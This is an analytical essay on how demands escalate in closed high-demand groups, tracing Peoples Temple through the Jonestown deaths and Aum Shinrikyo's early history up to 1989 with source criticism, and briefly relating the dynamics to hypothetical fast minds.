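# Escalation of norms in closed high-demand groups under charismatic leaders

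## What high-demand groups are and what it means for their norms to escalate

A high-demand group claims most of a member's time, property, relationships and obedience. Many are religious, some are political, and very few ever kill anyone. Three of the exceptions became famous. Peoples Temple, an American church, ended in 918 deaths in Guyana in 1978. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese movement that began as a yoga and meditation group, attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995. The members of Heaven's Gate, an American group that expected to pass to a higher level of existence, killed themselves in 1997. As far as anyone has shown, nobody joined these groups intending to kill or die. People joined for racial equality, enlightenment or a place in heaven, and what the group expected of them grew by stages.

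How norms escalate in high-demand groups also matters for secluded teams of fast minds, which nobody has yet observed. Fast minds are human or human-like minds, such as hypothetical brain emulations, that think many times faster than ordinary people.

### Cults, new religious movements, high-demand groups

High-demand groups are commonly called "cults". The word comes from the Latin *cultus*, meaning worship, and historians still write of the cult of the Virgin Mary. Harvey notes in *Abuse in New Religious Movements* that scholars have linked the word's use as a label for a problematic religion to Protestant movements of the mid-nineteenth century.

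In ordinary speech, a "cult" is a group that brainwashes and exploits people and may end in mass suicide. In *The Not-So-New Religious Movements*, the sociologist Eileen Barker (2014) argues for dropping the word because anyone who builds those traits into the definition can no longer find out whether a particular movement has them. Since the 1970s many scholars have therefore preferred "new religious movement", which Barker defines as a religion whose members are mostly first-generation converts. Inform, a British charity that collects information on minority religions, had over 4,500 religious organisations on file when Barker wrote.

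That definition suits a comparison of converts with people born into a faith, but it is less useful for studying escalating demands. A new religion may ask for no more than an evening a week, and a political sect can take over a member's life as thoroughly as any church. The term "high-demand group" suits that purpose better. *Twist how beliefs may come and go*, an article from CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, describes such groups as "socially closed and doctrinally authoritarian".

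Joseph Laycock (2024), in *A Cult by Any Other Name*, argues that "high-demand" now carries the same prejudice as "cult" while sounding more expert. Dean Kelley introduced "high demand movements" in a 1972 book on why conservative churches were growing. He meant it as an ideal type, a deliberately simplified model for sorting observations, but by 1979 opponents of cults had adopted the phrase as a more persuasive synonym. Laycock's objection has force, though defining the term by things an outsider could in principle check (hours, money, contacts, orders obeyed) and leaving harm out of the definition partly answers it. A strict monastery then counts as a high-demand group, which seems right.

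### Charismatic authority

An abbot, though, answers to a written rule and to superiors. Jim Jones, who led Peoples Temple, had a Planning Commission of about a hundred people to discuss large decisions, but made them himself.

The German sociologist Max Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, distinguished three reasons people accept authority as legitimate. They obey an official because the law gives the office its powers, a hereditary chief because custom gives the chief authority, and a charismatic leader because they believe that this person has exceptional gifts. This definition of charisma depends entirely on what followers believe, so Weber classed Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, with the prophets even though he thought Smith might have been a sophisticated swindler.

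Two features of charismatic authority bear on escalation. First, the leader can create obligations at will, which Weber expresses with the formula "It is written . . . , but I say unto you". No statute or precedent rules out a new demand. Second, the authority lasts only as long as followers believe in the leader's gift, so the leader has to keep proving it. Weber's example is imperial China, where a drought or flood could oblige the emperor to do public penance or even abdicate.

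Pure charisma also has no career officials or rules of succession. Swatos explains in *Routinization* that it cannot directly survive the loss of the leader. To outlast its founder, a group has to turn the founder's personal authority into something inherited or written down, and the founder may not welcome either change.

The sociologist Thomas Robbins writes in the *Charisma* entry of the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society that such leaders have neither institutional restraints nor institutional supports. A leader who fears that belief is fading, or that staff are becoming established in their own posts, can keep the group in permanent crisis. Picking quarrels with outsiders makes members more loyal. Turmoil also drives out less committed members, so those who remain hear fewer objections to the next extreme demand. Robbins cites D. P. Johnson's 1979 analysis of Peoples Temple, in which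 each step Jones took to defend his authority created new threats to it, which called for further steps.

Robbins, drawing on fellow sociologist Roy Wallis, argues that charisma explains the leader's conduct better than the followers'. Saying that people obeyed Jones because he was charismatic is close to saying that they obeyed him because they believed in him, so their conduct needs a separate explanation.

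### Norms, beliefs and steps

A norm is what members expect each other to do and will punish each other for not doing, whatever they privately believe. A show of hands at a meeting can therefore reveal a group's norm but very little about its members' beliefs. Weber observed that whole groups can feign loyalty, out of self-interest or because they see no acceptable alternative. In *Peoples Temple*, Rebecca Moore (2006) writes that some of the Temple's members knew that Jones staged his faith healings but thought this unimportant beside the work for racial equality. Later, in Guyana, Jones mocked the idea of heaven in front of people who had quietly remained Christians.

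Escalation of norms is a series of changes in which each accepted demand becomes the baseline for a more extreme one. Suppose twelve people share a house with a teacher they admire. If the teacher asks on the first evening for everything they earn, all twelve refuse. But suppose the teacher asks for a tenth instead, and each member will accept any request that adds no more than ten percentage points to what everyone already gives. By the tenth request, they are handing over everything. Each member still applies the same test as on the first evening, but to a higher baseline.

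To make the example of the house more realistic, suppose nine members privately think forty per cent is fair and three think twenty, so the average opinion is thirty-five. When the demand reaches forty, the three leave. The average in the house is now forty, although nobody has changed their mind. This is selection by departure, a shift in a group's average view caused by moderate members leaving. Next the teacher asks for fifty. All nine think this is too much, but they pay because each sees the other eight paying, remembers the long evening of questions faced by the last person who grumbled, and has already given up a flat. The norm is now fifty per cent, though the members still privately think forty is fair.

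All this rests on an assumption, that people judge a demand against the previous one and lose sight of where they began. Four factors might make the assumption truer in a closed group than elsewhere:

- **Isolation** removes the people who still live by the old baseline.
- **Control of outside information** is a separate matter from distance. Outside information means news, opinions and criticism that reach members without passing through the leadership. Jonestown, the Temple's settlement in Guyana, had a short-wave radio, but its residents got much of their news from Jones, who read Soviet and Eastern Bloc reports over the loudspeakers.
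- **Commitment escalation** is a growing willingness to give more because one has already given much. It goes along with a rising exit cost, which is what a member loses or risks by leaving. CREST counts here both what people have built inside the group, such as a marriage, and the friendships they broke off to join it.
- **The leader's role** covers who proposes each step and who knows about it. Often an inner circle, the few members who share the leader's plans and carry out orders hidden from the rest, lives by harsher norms than everyone else. After senior members of Aum began to confess in 1995, between eighty and ninety per cent of the membership left.

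### Internal causes and outside pressure

All four factors are internal causes. The other type of explanation is outside pressure from opponents, relatives, the media or the state. Moore, who lost a sister at Jonestown, argues that writers on the Temple have neglected outside pressure. From 1976, former members and relatives lobbied several government agencies. One of these, the Social Security Administration, temporarily held up the pension cheques that helped to feed the settlement. Moore asks what would have happened if the residents had not felt under constant attack.

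The order of events limits how much outside pressure can explain. Moore also reports that suicide had come up in the Temple as early as 1973, three years before the lobbying began. In Aum, the beatings and the first murder came before the hostile press campaign of October 1989, and the group's own conduct brought on much of the pressure it faced. Outside pressure may well have hastened both endings, but it is harder to see how those campaigns could have started the process.

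### How fast did it happen?

Most of the dates below for Peoples Temple and Aum come from the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Peoples Temple Timeline* and *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*.

| | Peoples Temple | Aum Shinrikyo | Heaven's Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding | 1954–56, Indianapolis | 1984, Tokyo | 1972, when the two founders met |
| Withdrawal from society | 1965, move to rural California; summer 1977, mass move to Guyana | 1987, first members renounce their families; August 1988, rural commune | 1976, end of recruiting and retreat to remote camps |
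| First death or talk of suicide | Talk of suicide by 1973 | Autumn 1988, a death that leaders concealed; February 1989, first murder | Talk of suicide around 1994 |
| End | 18 November 1978 | 20 March 1995, followed by mass arrests | March 1997 |
| Membership | Perhaps 5,000 at its peak; about 1,000 in Guyana | 15 at the start; up to 50,000 in the early 1990s | About 200 in the mid-1970s; about 40 at the end |
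| Deaths | 918, including five people shot at an airstrip | At least 25, of whom 20 died in two gas attacks | 39 |

Several of these figures are uncertain. The Temple claimed 20,000 members, but regular attendance was two to three thousand. Aum's figure of 50,000 comes from Amy Weber's *Aum Shinrikyo (religious movement)* (2024) and must include many people who never lived in a commune. The timeline lists thirteen deaths in the Tokyo attack, while the Council on Foreign Relations' backgrounder *Aum Shinrikyo* lists twelve.

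How quickly these groups escalated depends on the starting point. The time from withdrawal to the first killing or suicide was about six months for Aum, counting from the opening of its commune; some sixteen months for Peoples Temple, counting from the mass move to Guyana (or thirteen years, counting from the move to California); and about twenty-one years for Heaven's Gate. The order reverses for the time from the first death or first talk of suicide to the end of the group, which was roughly three years for Heaven's Gate, five for Peoples Temple, and six and a half for Aum. Heaven's Gate lived in seclusion longest before anyone raised the idea of suicide, then escalated fastest. So seclusion by itself does not determine how fast a group escalates, and a long quiet period is weak evidence of safety.

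For a fast mind, subjective time (time as the mind experiences it) is calendar time multiplied by the mind's speed. At a hundred times human speed, sixteen months of group life would fit into five days and twenty-one years into eleven weeks. This holds only if the process moves at the speed of the members' thinking. Some steps in these histories depended on outside events, such as an election or a congressman's visit, which would not come sooner for faster minds.

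### What the evidence can bear

Writers chose these three cases because they ended badly. A history of Jonestown can establish the order of events, and so rule out some causes, but it cannot show that a charismatic leader or a remote site makes violence likely, because many peaceful groups have had both. Testing that requires comparing violent groups with those peaceful ones, but there are so few violent groups that reclassifying one can change the result.

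The testimony is biased. Barker observes that members keep quiet about embarrassing secrets, opponents collect only what is bad, and journalists want what is shocking. CREST points out that people who left on bad terms tend to tell a darker story than those who left on good ones. According to Moore, most of the bizarre stories that reporters printed in the weeks after Jonestown turned out to be false. Recordings from the time are better evidence, and many survive from Jonestown, though Jones often stopped and restarted the tape.

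Laboratory experiments can change one factor, hold the others fixed and measure the result, which histories cannot do. But the subjects are usually strangers, the session lasts an hour or so, and the demands are mild because no ethics committee would allow harsher ones. An experiment can show that a small request makes a larger one easier to accept, but not that a thousand such requests lead to murder. Formal models can cover any length of time, but they show only what follows from their assumptions, as in the example of the twelve people in the house.

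Groups of AI agents are the newest source of evidence. Researchers can run the same group hundreds of times and read every message, which is impossible with a commune. But the agents learned from human writing, presumably including accounts of Jonestown, so when they behave like a human group it is hard to tell whether the situation produced the behaviour or they are imitating what they have read. They also have no savings or families to lose, so they are a poor test of exit costs.

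## Peoples Temple: from an integrated church to the deaths at Jonestown, 1955–1978

Jim Jones opened his first church in Indianapolis in 1954 and asked its white members to worship beside black people, which few white Americans then did. He incorporated the church in 1955 and renamed it Peoples Temple a year later. Members ran a soup kitchen and care homes, because Jones took literally the passage in the Book of Acts where the first Christians hold their goods in common. In 1961 he became director of the city's Human Rights Commission, and Moore reports that Jones received death threats for his work against segregation. This early experience of real enemies probably made it easier for members to believe in the imaginary ones that came much later.

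Jones next demanded that his followers leave home. In January 1962 the magazine *Esquire* listed the safest places in a nuclear war. Jones, who had had a vision of such a war, took his family to one of those places, in Brazil. He returned in 1965 and that July led part of his congregation to another, Redwood Valley in northern California. The World Religions and Spirituality Project puts the number of migrants at about 140 and Moore at about seventy, roughly half of them black and half white. Ross Case, a minister who had helped lead the Indianapolis church, quit shortly after the move. According to Moore (2009), in *Understanding Jonestown and Peoples Temple*, the growing worship of Jones disgusted him.

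### Property, confession and punishment

In California, members could "go communal", handing over their wages in return for a room, meals and a small allowance. Pensioners gave their Social Security payments in return for care. CDAMM's *Jim Jones, Jonestown, and the Peoples Temple of the Disciples of Christ*, an entry in an online dictionary of apocalyptic movements, dates the pooling of money to 1965. The arrangement was a good bargain for poor pensioners, but members who had given the Temple a lot of property stood to lose a great deal by leaving. Al and Jeannie Mills, a couple who left in 1975, had by then signed over nineteen houses.

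Public confession was mild at first. In Indianapolis, small groups of members criticised each other for falling short, a practice called "corrective fellowship". In Redwood Valley this became a Tuesday meeting called "catharsis". Patricia Cartmell, who had moved from Indianapolis, described it as a chance for anyone to air a grievance, even against Jones, and quoted the Bible's instruction to "confess your faults one to another".

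The penalties grew more severe. Moore draws on the diary of Edith Roller, a former college professor who recorded Temple life over several thousand pages. In April 1976 Roller wrote that Jones had someone bite a small boy who had bitten a girl, then sent the boy to scrub with a toothbrush for a second night in a row. Adults had to box each other. Neva Sly left in February 1976 after a beating with a rubber hose, and the manager of the radio station KFRC saw the welts on her legs. It is less clear how early the beatings began, but by 1972 a San Francisco reporter, Lester Kinsolving, had collected stories of punishment at group meetings. According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project, the whole congregation heard the evidence and voted on both the verdict and the sentence. Someone who had voted for another member's beating could not easily object to the practice later.

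Members also signed confessions to crimes they had not committed. In surviving notes, people claim to have assassinated President Kennedy or abused children. One writer confessed to the robberies and kidnapping carried out by the Symbionese Liberation Army, a small band of Californian revolutionaries, which dates the note to 1974 or later. Moore counts these papers among the Temple's means of control, along with the affidavits and property transfers that its lawyer, Tim Stoen, supervised. Saying false things in public, on request, also became an ordinary part of membership. In meetings, Jones pressed every man to declare himself homosexual, and eventually they all did. David Wise, a former Temple minister, recalled that men claimed to have had sex with Jones, whether they had or not, to protect him.

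Most people who attended on Sundays saw none of this. Moore describes the Temple as a pyramid, with ordinary worshippers at the base, communal members above them, then the Planning Commission, and a handful of people close to Jones at the top. Life was harshest near the top. Moore has a personal stake in this history, since two of her sisters died in Guyana and one of them, Carolyn Layton, belonged to the innermost circle. Moore's parents visited the Temple often and hosted Jones at home, but learned very little of what went on inside.

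### The first talk of suicide

In 1973 eight young members left the Temple together. Their letter excused Jones and blamed his staff, who they said had filled the leadership with white people and talked about sex when they should have been talking about socialism. According to Jeannie Mills, the day after the eight left, Jones raised the possibility of collective suicide with the Planning Commission, which then had about 37 members, and nobody was very eager.

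Mills published her account in 1979, as an opponent of the Temple and after the deaths, so hindsight may have sharpened it. But the departures had badly shaken the leaders, as a document from the time shows. On 8 October 1973 the Temple's board resolved to set up a mission in Guyana, a small, English-speaking South American republic with a socialist government. The walkout by eight students thus led to a plan for escape and, if Mills is right, a plan for death.

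In 1976 Jones gave members of the Planning Commission wine and then told them they had drunk poison. He wanted to see how they would react, and afterwards he told them they were safe. The story comes from a 1982 book by the journalists Tim Reiterman and John Jacobs, which the World Religions and Spirituality Project cites. When Jones proposed suicide in 1973, the Commission was able to reject the idea, but this time he told them only after they had drunk the wine. Those who stayed on the Commission afterwards had accepted that he might do such a thing to them. They numbered perhaps a hundred at most, out of several thousand Temple members.

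### Opponents, and the move to Guyana

The sociologist Hall (1987) warns in *Gone From the Promised Land* that popular books about the Temple took their premises from its opponents, who had a strong motive after the deaths to clear themselves of blame. The opponents had also had good reasons to oppose the Temple, since some had been beaten or had lost their property, and nearly all had left a child, a parent or a spouse in the group.

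In the summer of 1977 they organised as the Concerned Relatives. The group filed lawsuits to drain the Temple's money, gave stories to the press and lobbied officials. In August *New West* magazine published an exposé in which ten former members described beatings, faked healings and dubious transfers of property. The Temple had tried hard to stop the article, but Moore shows that this backfired, because the attempt itself became news and more defectors came forward.

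The most bitter dispute was over a small boy, John Victor Stoen. His mother, Grace, left the Temple in 1976, and her husband Tim, the lawyer, left in June 1977. Two weeks after the boy's birth, Tim Stoen had signed an affidavit naming Jones as the father, and most members believed it. Jones took the child to Guyana and kept him there. On 18 November 1977 a California court awarded physical custody to Grace. Jones too now had a reason not to leave Guyana, because he risked arrest if he returned to California without the boy. The residents of Jonestown had real enemies, although they overestimated them. By the end of January 1978 Stoen had persuaded almost a hundred members of Congress to contact the State Department about the case, and he told officials that he would recover his son "by force if necessary". Another father plotted to kidnap his adult daughter in Guyana's capital, Georgetown,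 and fly her out, but the plot failed.

The mass move had begun before the exposé appeared. Some forty pioneers were living at the settlement early in 1977, and almost 400 people joined them in April and another 500 or so by the end of the year. According to Moore, Hall argues that the main cause was a tax ruling against a Temple company, which threatened its income from caring for the elderly. The leaders and the most committed members were among those who went, while the less committed largely stayed in California. This made the settlement's membership more committed, just as if the less committed had left the group. One member who remained in San Francisco later wrote that she had eaten and slept well there, and had felt a relief she would never have admitted.

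### What changed in Jonestown

Accounts of life at the settlement conflict, including about the food. Deborah Layton, who fled in May 1978, described rice at every meal and vegetables two or three times a week. Odell Rhodes, who escaped on the last day, remembered plenty to eat, at least until the end of 1977. Roller's 1978 diary records meat once or twice a week and vegetables often. Moore thinks that knowing about the deaths coloured everything survivors remembered. Roller, who died with the others, wrote without that knowledge, but her diary still needs some caution because members informed on each other. The leaders censored letters home, so these contain no complaints, though they are useful on what people grew, cooked and repaired.

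The sources are more consistent about how hard it was to leave. Jonestown lay about 150 miles from Georgetown, and residents reached it by boat or small plane, then by tractor through the jungle. The leaders restricted travel, and anyone who went to the capital had to leave family members behind. Residents could be punished just for saying they wanted to leave. When a young woman said that she would like to return to Texas, the settlement put her on trial. Her father and sister spoke about how bad Texas had been, a jury found her guilty, and her sentence included talking to twenty old people a day and smiling. Staff in a special unit kept some dissidents sedated. In October 1978 the settlement's doctor told a meeting that two patients there were deathly ill because they kept asking to go back to the United States.

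The leaders ran the radio link to Georgetown and San Francisco. Jones told residents over the loudspeakers that the American government had put black people in concentration camps, and residents had to take tests on what they heard in his broadcasts. Roller noted that on 13 June 1978 Jones read out the names of those who had failed the socialism test and gave them six hours of extra classes.

Outsiders often visited Jonestown. Roller recorded guests on thirty days in 1978, and an American consul interviewed 75 residents over three visits. Jones prepared residents for visitors by playing a reporter while they practised their answers. On one tape a woman lists rice among the foods they eat, and he tells her to forget the rice and name the meat first. A man says he works eight hours a day and then gives his shift as seven to six, and the crowd laughs. Everyone present knew they were rehearsing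 a deception, and they seem to have enjoyed it. Embassy staff who visited on 7 November 1978 reported that the members they met seemed generally happy, but visitors could not learn much from people who had practised their answers together.

Residents were also very tired. They worked up to eleven hours a day and had no time off until late in the summer of 1978, when Sunday afternoons became free. Meetings and classes took up the evenings, and Jones sometimes talked over the loudspeakers far into the night.

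Accounts differ on how much Jones still controlled. Maaga (1998), in *From Jones the Person to Jonestown the Community*, argues that his authority shrank in Guyana. Farming and medicine needed specialists, faith healing had stopped, and drugs had made him unreliable; by November 1978 he could not walk without help. In her view, power passed to an inner circle of mostly women, perhaps including the power to carry out the deaths. However, Moore quotes a 1978 memo to Jones in which Harriet Tropp, one of the settlement's leaders, wrote that they had wrecked the road by trying to improve it in the rainy season. Experienced people had advised against the work, but it went ahead because "Dad wants it done". Tropp wrote that nobody was willing to oppose him, even when he was wrong. Both accounts could be right if Jones no longer ran the settlement but was still the one person nobody would contradict,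 which may have been more dangerous for a group drifting towards suicide than if he had still been a competent dictator.

### White nights and rehearsals

In September 1977 a lawyer for the Stoens came to Jonestown to serve court papers on Jones. Jones declared that the settlement was under attack, and for six days men, women and children stood around its edge with machetes and farm tools, eating and sleeping in shifts. This was probably the first of the "white nights", emergencies that Jones called whenever he saw a threat, for example when friendly ministers were out of the country. The name reversed the usual association of black with bad, as in "blackmail". The response to the lawyer's visit suggests how outside pressure worked on the group, because Jones took a real event and presented it as an attack.

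During white nights, people stood up and said they would kill their relatives and themselves before they would surrender. Laura Johnston Kohl, a survivor, recalled that a banquet with fried chicken followed. This was a considerable reward for people who lived mainly on rice.

Suicide rehearsals were a separate practice. CDAMM reports that in February 1978 the leaders announced a coup against the Guyanese government and said that everyone must now die. Residents lined up to drink what they took to be poison, and those who objected had to drink first. After about 45 minutes, Jones told them that it had been a drill. Residents learned to keep quiet to avoid drinking first, and they learned that obeying was safe. Jones had tried this test on his Planning Commission in 1976 and now applied it to the whole settlement, including children.

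The World Religions and Spirituality Project counts at least six rehearsals in 1978, using Roller's diary, Deborah Layton's account and other records. Hindsight cannot explain all of this evidence, because two defectors reported suicide drills months before the deaths, Yolanda Crawford in April 1978 and Layton in June.

Jones took the term "revolutionary suicide" from Huey Newton, a founder of the Black Panther Party. Newton had meant that people who fight an unjust state should expect it to kill them, but Jones used the term to mean killing oneself. In October 1978, less than a month before the deaths, residents recorded their reasons for preferring death to a return to America. Roller, usually dry in tone, said she was glad that her death would mean something.

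Tapes like this show what members expected each other to say. Some speakers surely meant what they said, but others had spent years confessing to things they had not done, and the two groups sound much the same on tape.

### The last meeting

Leo Ryan, a California congressman whom the Concerned Relatives had won over, reached Jonestown on 17 November 1978 with several of them and a group of journalists. He called his trip neutral, but the residents saw their worst enemies arriving with the power of the American government behind them. Ryan told them that evening that the settlement seemed to be the best thing that had happened to many of them, and they cheered. But someone slipped a reporter a note asking for help to get out, and by the next afternoon about sixteen people had asked to leave, including two families who had been with Jones since Indianapolis. A resident attacked Ryan with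 a knife but did not seriously injure him. Gunmen from Jonestown then killed Ryan, three journalists and one of the departing members at the airstrip, six miles away.

Jones had meanwhile called everyone to the central pavilion. An American diplomat found a 44-minute tape of the meeting six days later, in a recorder at the foot of Jones's chair. The FBI catalogued it as Q042. The tape has as many as eighty breaks, and the Jonestown Institute's *Transcribing Q042, The Death Tape* makes a good case that Jones caused them by muting the microphone or signalling to an assistant. Faint music from an earlier recording continues through many of the breaks, so it is unlikely that anyone cut the tape afterwards. The tape is therefore a record of what Jones wanted to keep. Tim Carter, who was there, remembers Jones's wife Marceline crying out in protest as children were dying, but her protest is not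 on the tape.

The fullest transcript is *Q042 Transcript of November 18 Project*, by Howard, Whicker and colleagues (2025). Jones begins by predicting that someone aboard Ryan's plane will shoot the pilot, but says he did not plan it. He says soldiers will then parachute in and torture the children, so it would be kinder for everyone to die first. He asks if anyone disagrees.

Christine Miller, a woman of about sixty, asks whether it is too late to go to Russia. The question was reasonable, because residents had been learning Russian for such a move. Jones answers that the killing has started and the Soviet Union will not take them now. Miller proposes an airlift and says that only twenty-odd people have left, too few for a thousand others to give up their lives over. Jones says that he will have someone call the Russians, but the transcribers found no evidence that anyone did. Sources disagree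 about who then made the best-remembered remark, that the babies deserve to live. Howard and colleagues attribute it to Miller, while Lane, one of the Temple's lawyers, attributes it to "another woman" in *Q042 Transcript, Mark Lane*.

Jones stays courteous almost throughout. He tells Miller that he likes her, that he values her as an agitator, and that she has a right to speak. Others do most of the silencing. The crowd applauds each of Jones's answers. Jim McElvane, a security chief who arrived from San Francisco two days earlier, tells Miller that she is alive only because of Jones. When Miller says that each person has a right to choose their own destiny, Lue Ester Lewis asks why she doesn't leave, then says she must be scared to die. Miller asks Jones to make Lewis sit down, and he replies that it is not proper to tell the leader what to do. Finally Miller asks whether he wants to see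 John Victor die. Shouting breaks out, and a woman accuses her of implying that Jones loves that boy more than the other children, so Miller has to defend herself against a charge unrelated to whether a thousand people should die. She complains that people get hostile when anyone has a different idea, and a little later says she has nothing more to say.

After about twenty minutes of tape, the gunmen return from the airstrip. Soon afterwards another woman says that she once felt "just like Christine felt", but that most of those who left that day were white, and it has broken her heart. So at least one other person in the pavilion had shared Miller's doubts, though nobody on the surviving tape spoke up for Miller while she was arguing. In laboratory groups, one ally makes dissent much easier. The woman's reason for giving up was also partly mistaken. Nearly everyone who left with Ryan was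 white, but neither she nor Jones knew that eleven black members had slipped away through the jungle that morning.

Jones cuts her short with the news that the congressman is dead, which ends any discussion of alternatives. A few armed men committed the crime, but Jones tells the crowd that all of them will suffer for it. He asks whether they will separate themselves from whoever fired, and they shout that they will not. Maria Katsaris, one of the inner circle, gives the practical instructions. Members thank Jones for their lives while children scream, and he scolds the parents for crying.

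### Suicide or murder?

At Jonestown, 909 people died. The World Religions and Spirituality Project counts 304 of them as under eighteen, and whatever the adults chose, these were murders. So were the deaths of some old people whose bodies lay in their beds. It is open to argument whether the remaining adults, somewhat fewer than 600, killed themselves or were murdered.

Guyana's chief pathologist, Leslie Mootoo, believed most of the dead had been murdered. After a brief inspection, he reported marks on 83 of 100 bodies that suggested someone else had given them the poison. Armed guards surrounded the pavilion, but Cecil Roberts, the senior police officer on the case, thought they had hardly been needed by the end, because Jones had the parents kill their children first and few would have wanted to live after that. Two witnesses support Roberts. Odell Rhodes said most people died "more or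 less willingly", and Grover Davis, who hid in a ditch, heard nobody refuse. Forensic evidence might have settled more of this, but the American authorities embalmed the bodies almost at once and carried out only seven autopsies.

Hall notes that only one woman objected at length and that nobody rushed forward to tip over the vat. He also observes that Jones never presented death as an individual choice. Jones proposed that everyone die together, so anyone who refused had to oppose the whole gathering. Adults who drank without a struggle had gone through months of rehearsals in which objectors went first, and they had just heard that soldiers were coming to torture their children. It is hard to call this consent, though many of them probably believed they were dying for a cause.

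According to Moore, Jones also radioed the order that day to the Temple's house in Georgetown, where about eighty members were staying, and to its headquarters in San Francisco. Members in both places had heard much of the same preaching as those at Jonestown, but Jones, the guards and the crowd in the pavilion were not there. Only one person obeyed, Sharon Amos in Georgetown, who killed her three children and herself. The comparison with Jonestown is rough because the groups were not identical and some members may not have heard the order in time.

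## Aum Shinrikyo: from a yoga class to nerve gas attacks, 1984–1995

In February 1984 Shoko Asahara and about fifteen followers opened a yoga centre in the Shibuya district of Tokyo. Asahara, whose real name was Chizuo Matsumoto, was a partially sighted 28-year-old acupuncturist with a conviction for selling unlicensed medicines. He had spent several years in Agonshu, a new religion that taught ways to get rid of bad karma, the future harm that a person's past deeds bring on them. *In the Wake of Aum* (Shimazono, 1995) traces many of Asahara's early ideas to Agonshu. Agonshu promised better fortune in this life, whereas Asahara offered *gedatsu*, a liberation from ordinary existence that he said he had reached in the Himalayas in 1986.

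The early recruits wanted yoga, enlightenment and supernatural powers. One law student who read occult magazines saw an article about Asahara's supposed levitation and went to a seminar in the winter of 1985–86. After graduating he took a job with a food company in his home area, but Asahara pressed him to become a live-in disciple, and in September 1986 he resigned and moved to Tokyo. The court that later sentenced him to death gave these details in its judgment, which the Courts of Japan have published.

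He was the fifth of Aum's renunciants, members who left their families, handed over their property and lived together. (The World Religions and Spirituality Project dates the first of them to 1987, a year later than the courts do.) By 1989 the terms had become stricter. According to the Tokyo District Court's 2004 judgment on Asahara, also published by the Courts of Japan, new renunciants promised to cut all contact with relatives and friends, copied out model pledges and wills, and left everything they owned to Aum. They also authorised Asahara to hold their funerals and to decide what should happen if an accident left them unconscious. Anyone who later wanted to leave had no savings and had broken with the people who might have helped.

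### Beatings as spiritual training

Many renunciants had given up careers expecting rapid progress, but Asahara had trouble showing them any. Shimazono points out that nobody could say exactly what liberation looked like. In 1987 and 1988 Asahara divided the path into stages. Eate (2008), in *The Replication and Excess of Disciplinary Power in Sekigun and Aum Shinrikyo*, explains that only Asahara could judge, from what disciples saw in meditation, whether they had reached the next stage. Those who succeeded received a new rank, a holy name or robes of a different colour, and disciples who had left a competitive society now competed for Asahara's approval.

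Asahara had also set Aum a target of bringing 30,000 people to liberation, which he taught would make nuclear war impossible. By the autumn of 1988, Aum had only 100 to 200 renunciants of any rank. According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project, he grew frustrated and began to beat reluctant members, including his wife, to make them train harder. Aum's teaching offered an excuse for the beatings, because members believed that suffering removed bad karma, so objecting to a beating meant refusing help.

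That August, Aum opened a headquarters near Mount Fuji. In sermons there, Asahara told the renunciants that anyone who could not do the work he assigned should leave, and that for them he was the god Shiva.

### Two deaths near Mount Fuji

According to the court, a lay member, Terayuki Majima, began to shout and behave strangely while training at the headquarters in late September 1988, and senior disciples accidentally killed him while trying to deal with him on Asahara's instructions. Eate instead describes an ascetic exercise that went wrong. Asahara told the leaders that publicity would stop Aum's work of salvation. He got them to agree not to call the police and had them burn the body.

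The people in the room may have thought this a small thing to agree to. Nobody had meant Majima to die, and a scandal would have hurt a cause for which they had given up everything else. But they had now broken the law for Aum, and each of them could ruin the others by talking. On 2 October, within days of the death, Asahara announced in a sermon that Aum was entering the stage of Vajrayana. Vajrayana is a branch of Buddhism, but he described it as a path with neither good nor evil. The judges did not connect the sermon with the death, though the timing suggests a link.

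Shuji Taguchi, a 21-year-old who did electrical work for Aum, had helped to burn Majima's body. In December Asahara moved him to selling Aum's books. Taguchi complained that the work earned him no spiritual merit and asked to go home and practise as a lay member. Asahara had disciples tie him up in a container meant for solitary meditation and play him recorded sermons. Taguchi then said he would leave Aum altogether, and even kill Asahara. In *Aum Shinrikyo's Spiritual Journey From Meditation to Mass Murder* (Fair Observer, 2015), Ian Reader, a scholar of Japanese religion, writes that Taguchi said he would report Majima's death to the police. The court found only that Asahara feared he would make it public.

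One night in early February 1989, Asahara gathered five senior disciples and asked whether they didn't think Taguchi's wish to leave was a problem. He told them to speak to Taguchi again and to "poa" (kill) him if he still meant to leave. All five accepted. Taguchi said he did not want to stay, and they killed him. The condition probably made the order easier to accept, because the disciples could tell themselves that the outcome depended on Taguchi.

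### Poa, or killing as a favour

In Tibetan Buddhism, *poa* means the transfer of consciousness, especially to a Buddha's world after death. Aum used the word in much the same sense for its funeral service, which Asahara performed for members and their relatives who had died. Ordinary Japanese Buddhism has similar rites, in which priests help the dead towards a better rebirth.

In Asahara's version, the help began before death. He argued that anyone who damaged Aum's mission would build up enough bad karma to spend aeons in hell. A liberated guru could foresee this, have the person killed before they committed the sin, and guide them to a better rebirth. By this reasoning, the killing benefited the victim and earned merit for the killer. The argument depended on a prediction that only the guru could check.

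Reader holds that the doctrine took this form in response to Majima's death and Taguchi's murder. The court's evidence complicates this a little. On 4 January 1987, about twenty months before Majima died, Asahara told a seminar that Tilopa, a Buddhist master, had cooked live fish and so sent their souls to a higher world. He added that a disciple willing to kill for the guru was well suited to one kind of yoga, and that a guru would give such an order only when the victim's time had come. But he then recommended the Buddha's rule against killing as the safe course.

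The idea came before any of the deaths, though as an exotic story with a warning attached. Asahara's motive for killing Taguchi was to keep him quiet, but the story gave him a way to present the killing to disciples who had joined to save people. On 24 September 1989, seven months after the murder, he went further in public, asking an audience in Tokyo to imagine a man who was bound for hell if he lived. If an enlightened person killed this man, he said, ordinary people would see a murder, but the wise would see that both had gained. He still called this the last stage of practice, which his listeners had not yet reached, although five of his disciples had already done something very like it.

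### The Sakamoto family

In May 1989 Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a Yokohama lawyer, began representing parents whose children had become renunciants. Tokyo officials had already delayed Aum's application for legal recognition as a religion because families had complained. Asahara took a crowd of followers to protest at the officials' office and then sued, and Aum won recognition in August.

On 2 October the magazine *Sunday Mainichi* began a seven-week series called "The Insanity of Aum Shinrikyo". It covered the "blood initiation", in which about thirty followers drank Asahara's blood after each giving at least a million yen. An Aum publication had cited research on the blood at a university medical school, but after Sakamoto asked the school about it, the magazine reported that no such research existed. He also criticised Aum on the radio and helped the parents set up a victims' association. On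 31 October three Aum leaders went to see him, and he told them the parents might take legal action.

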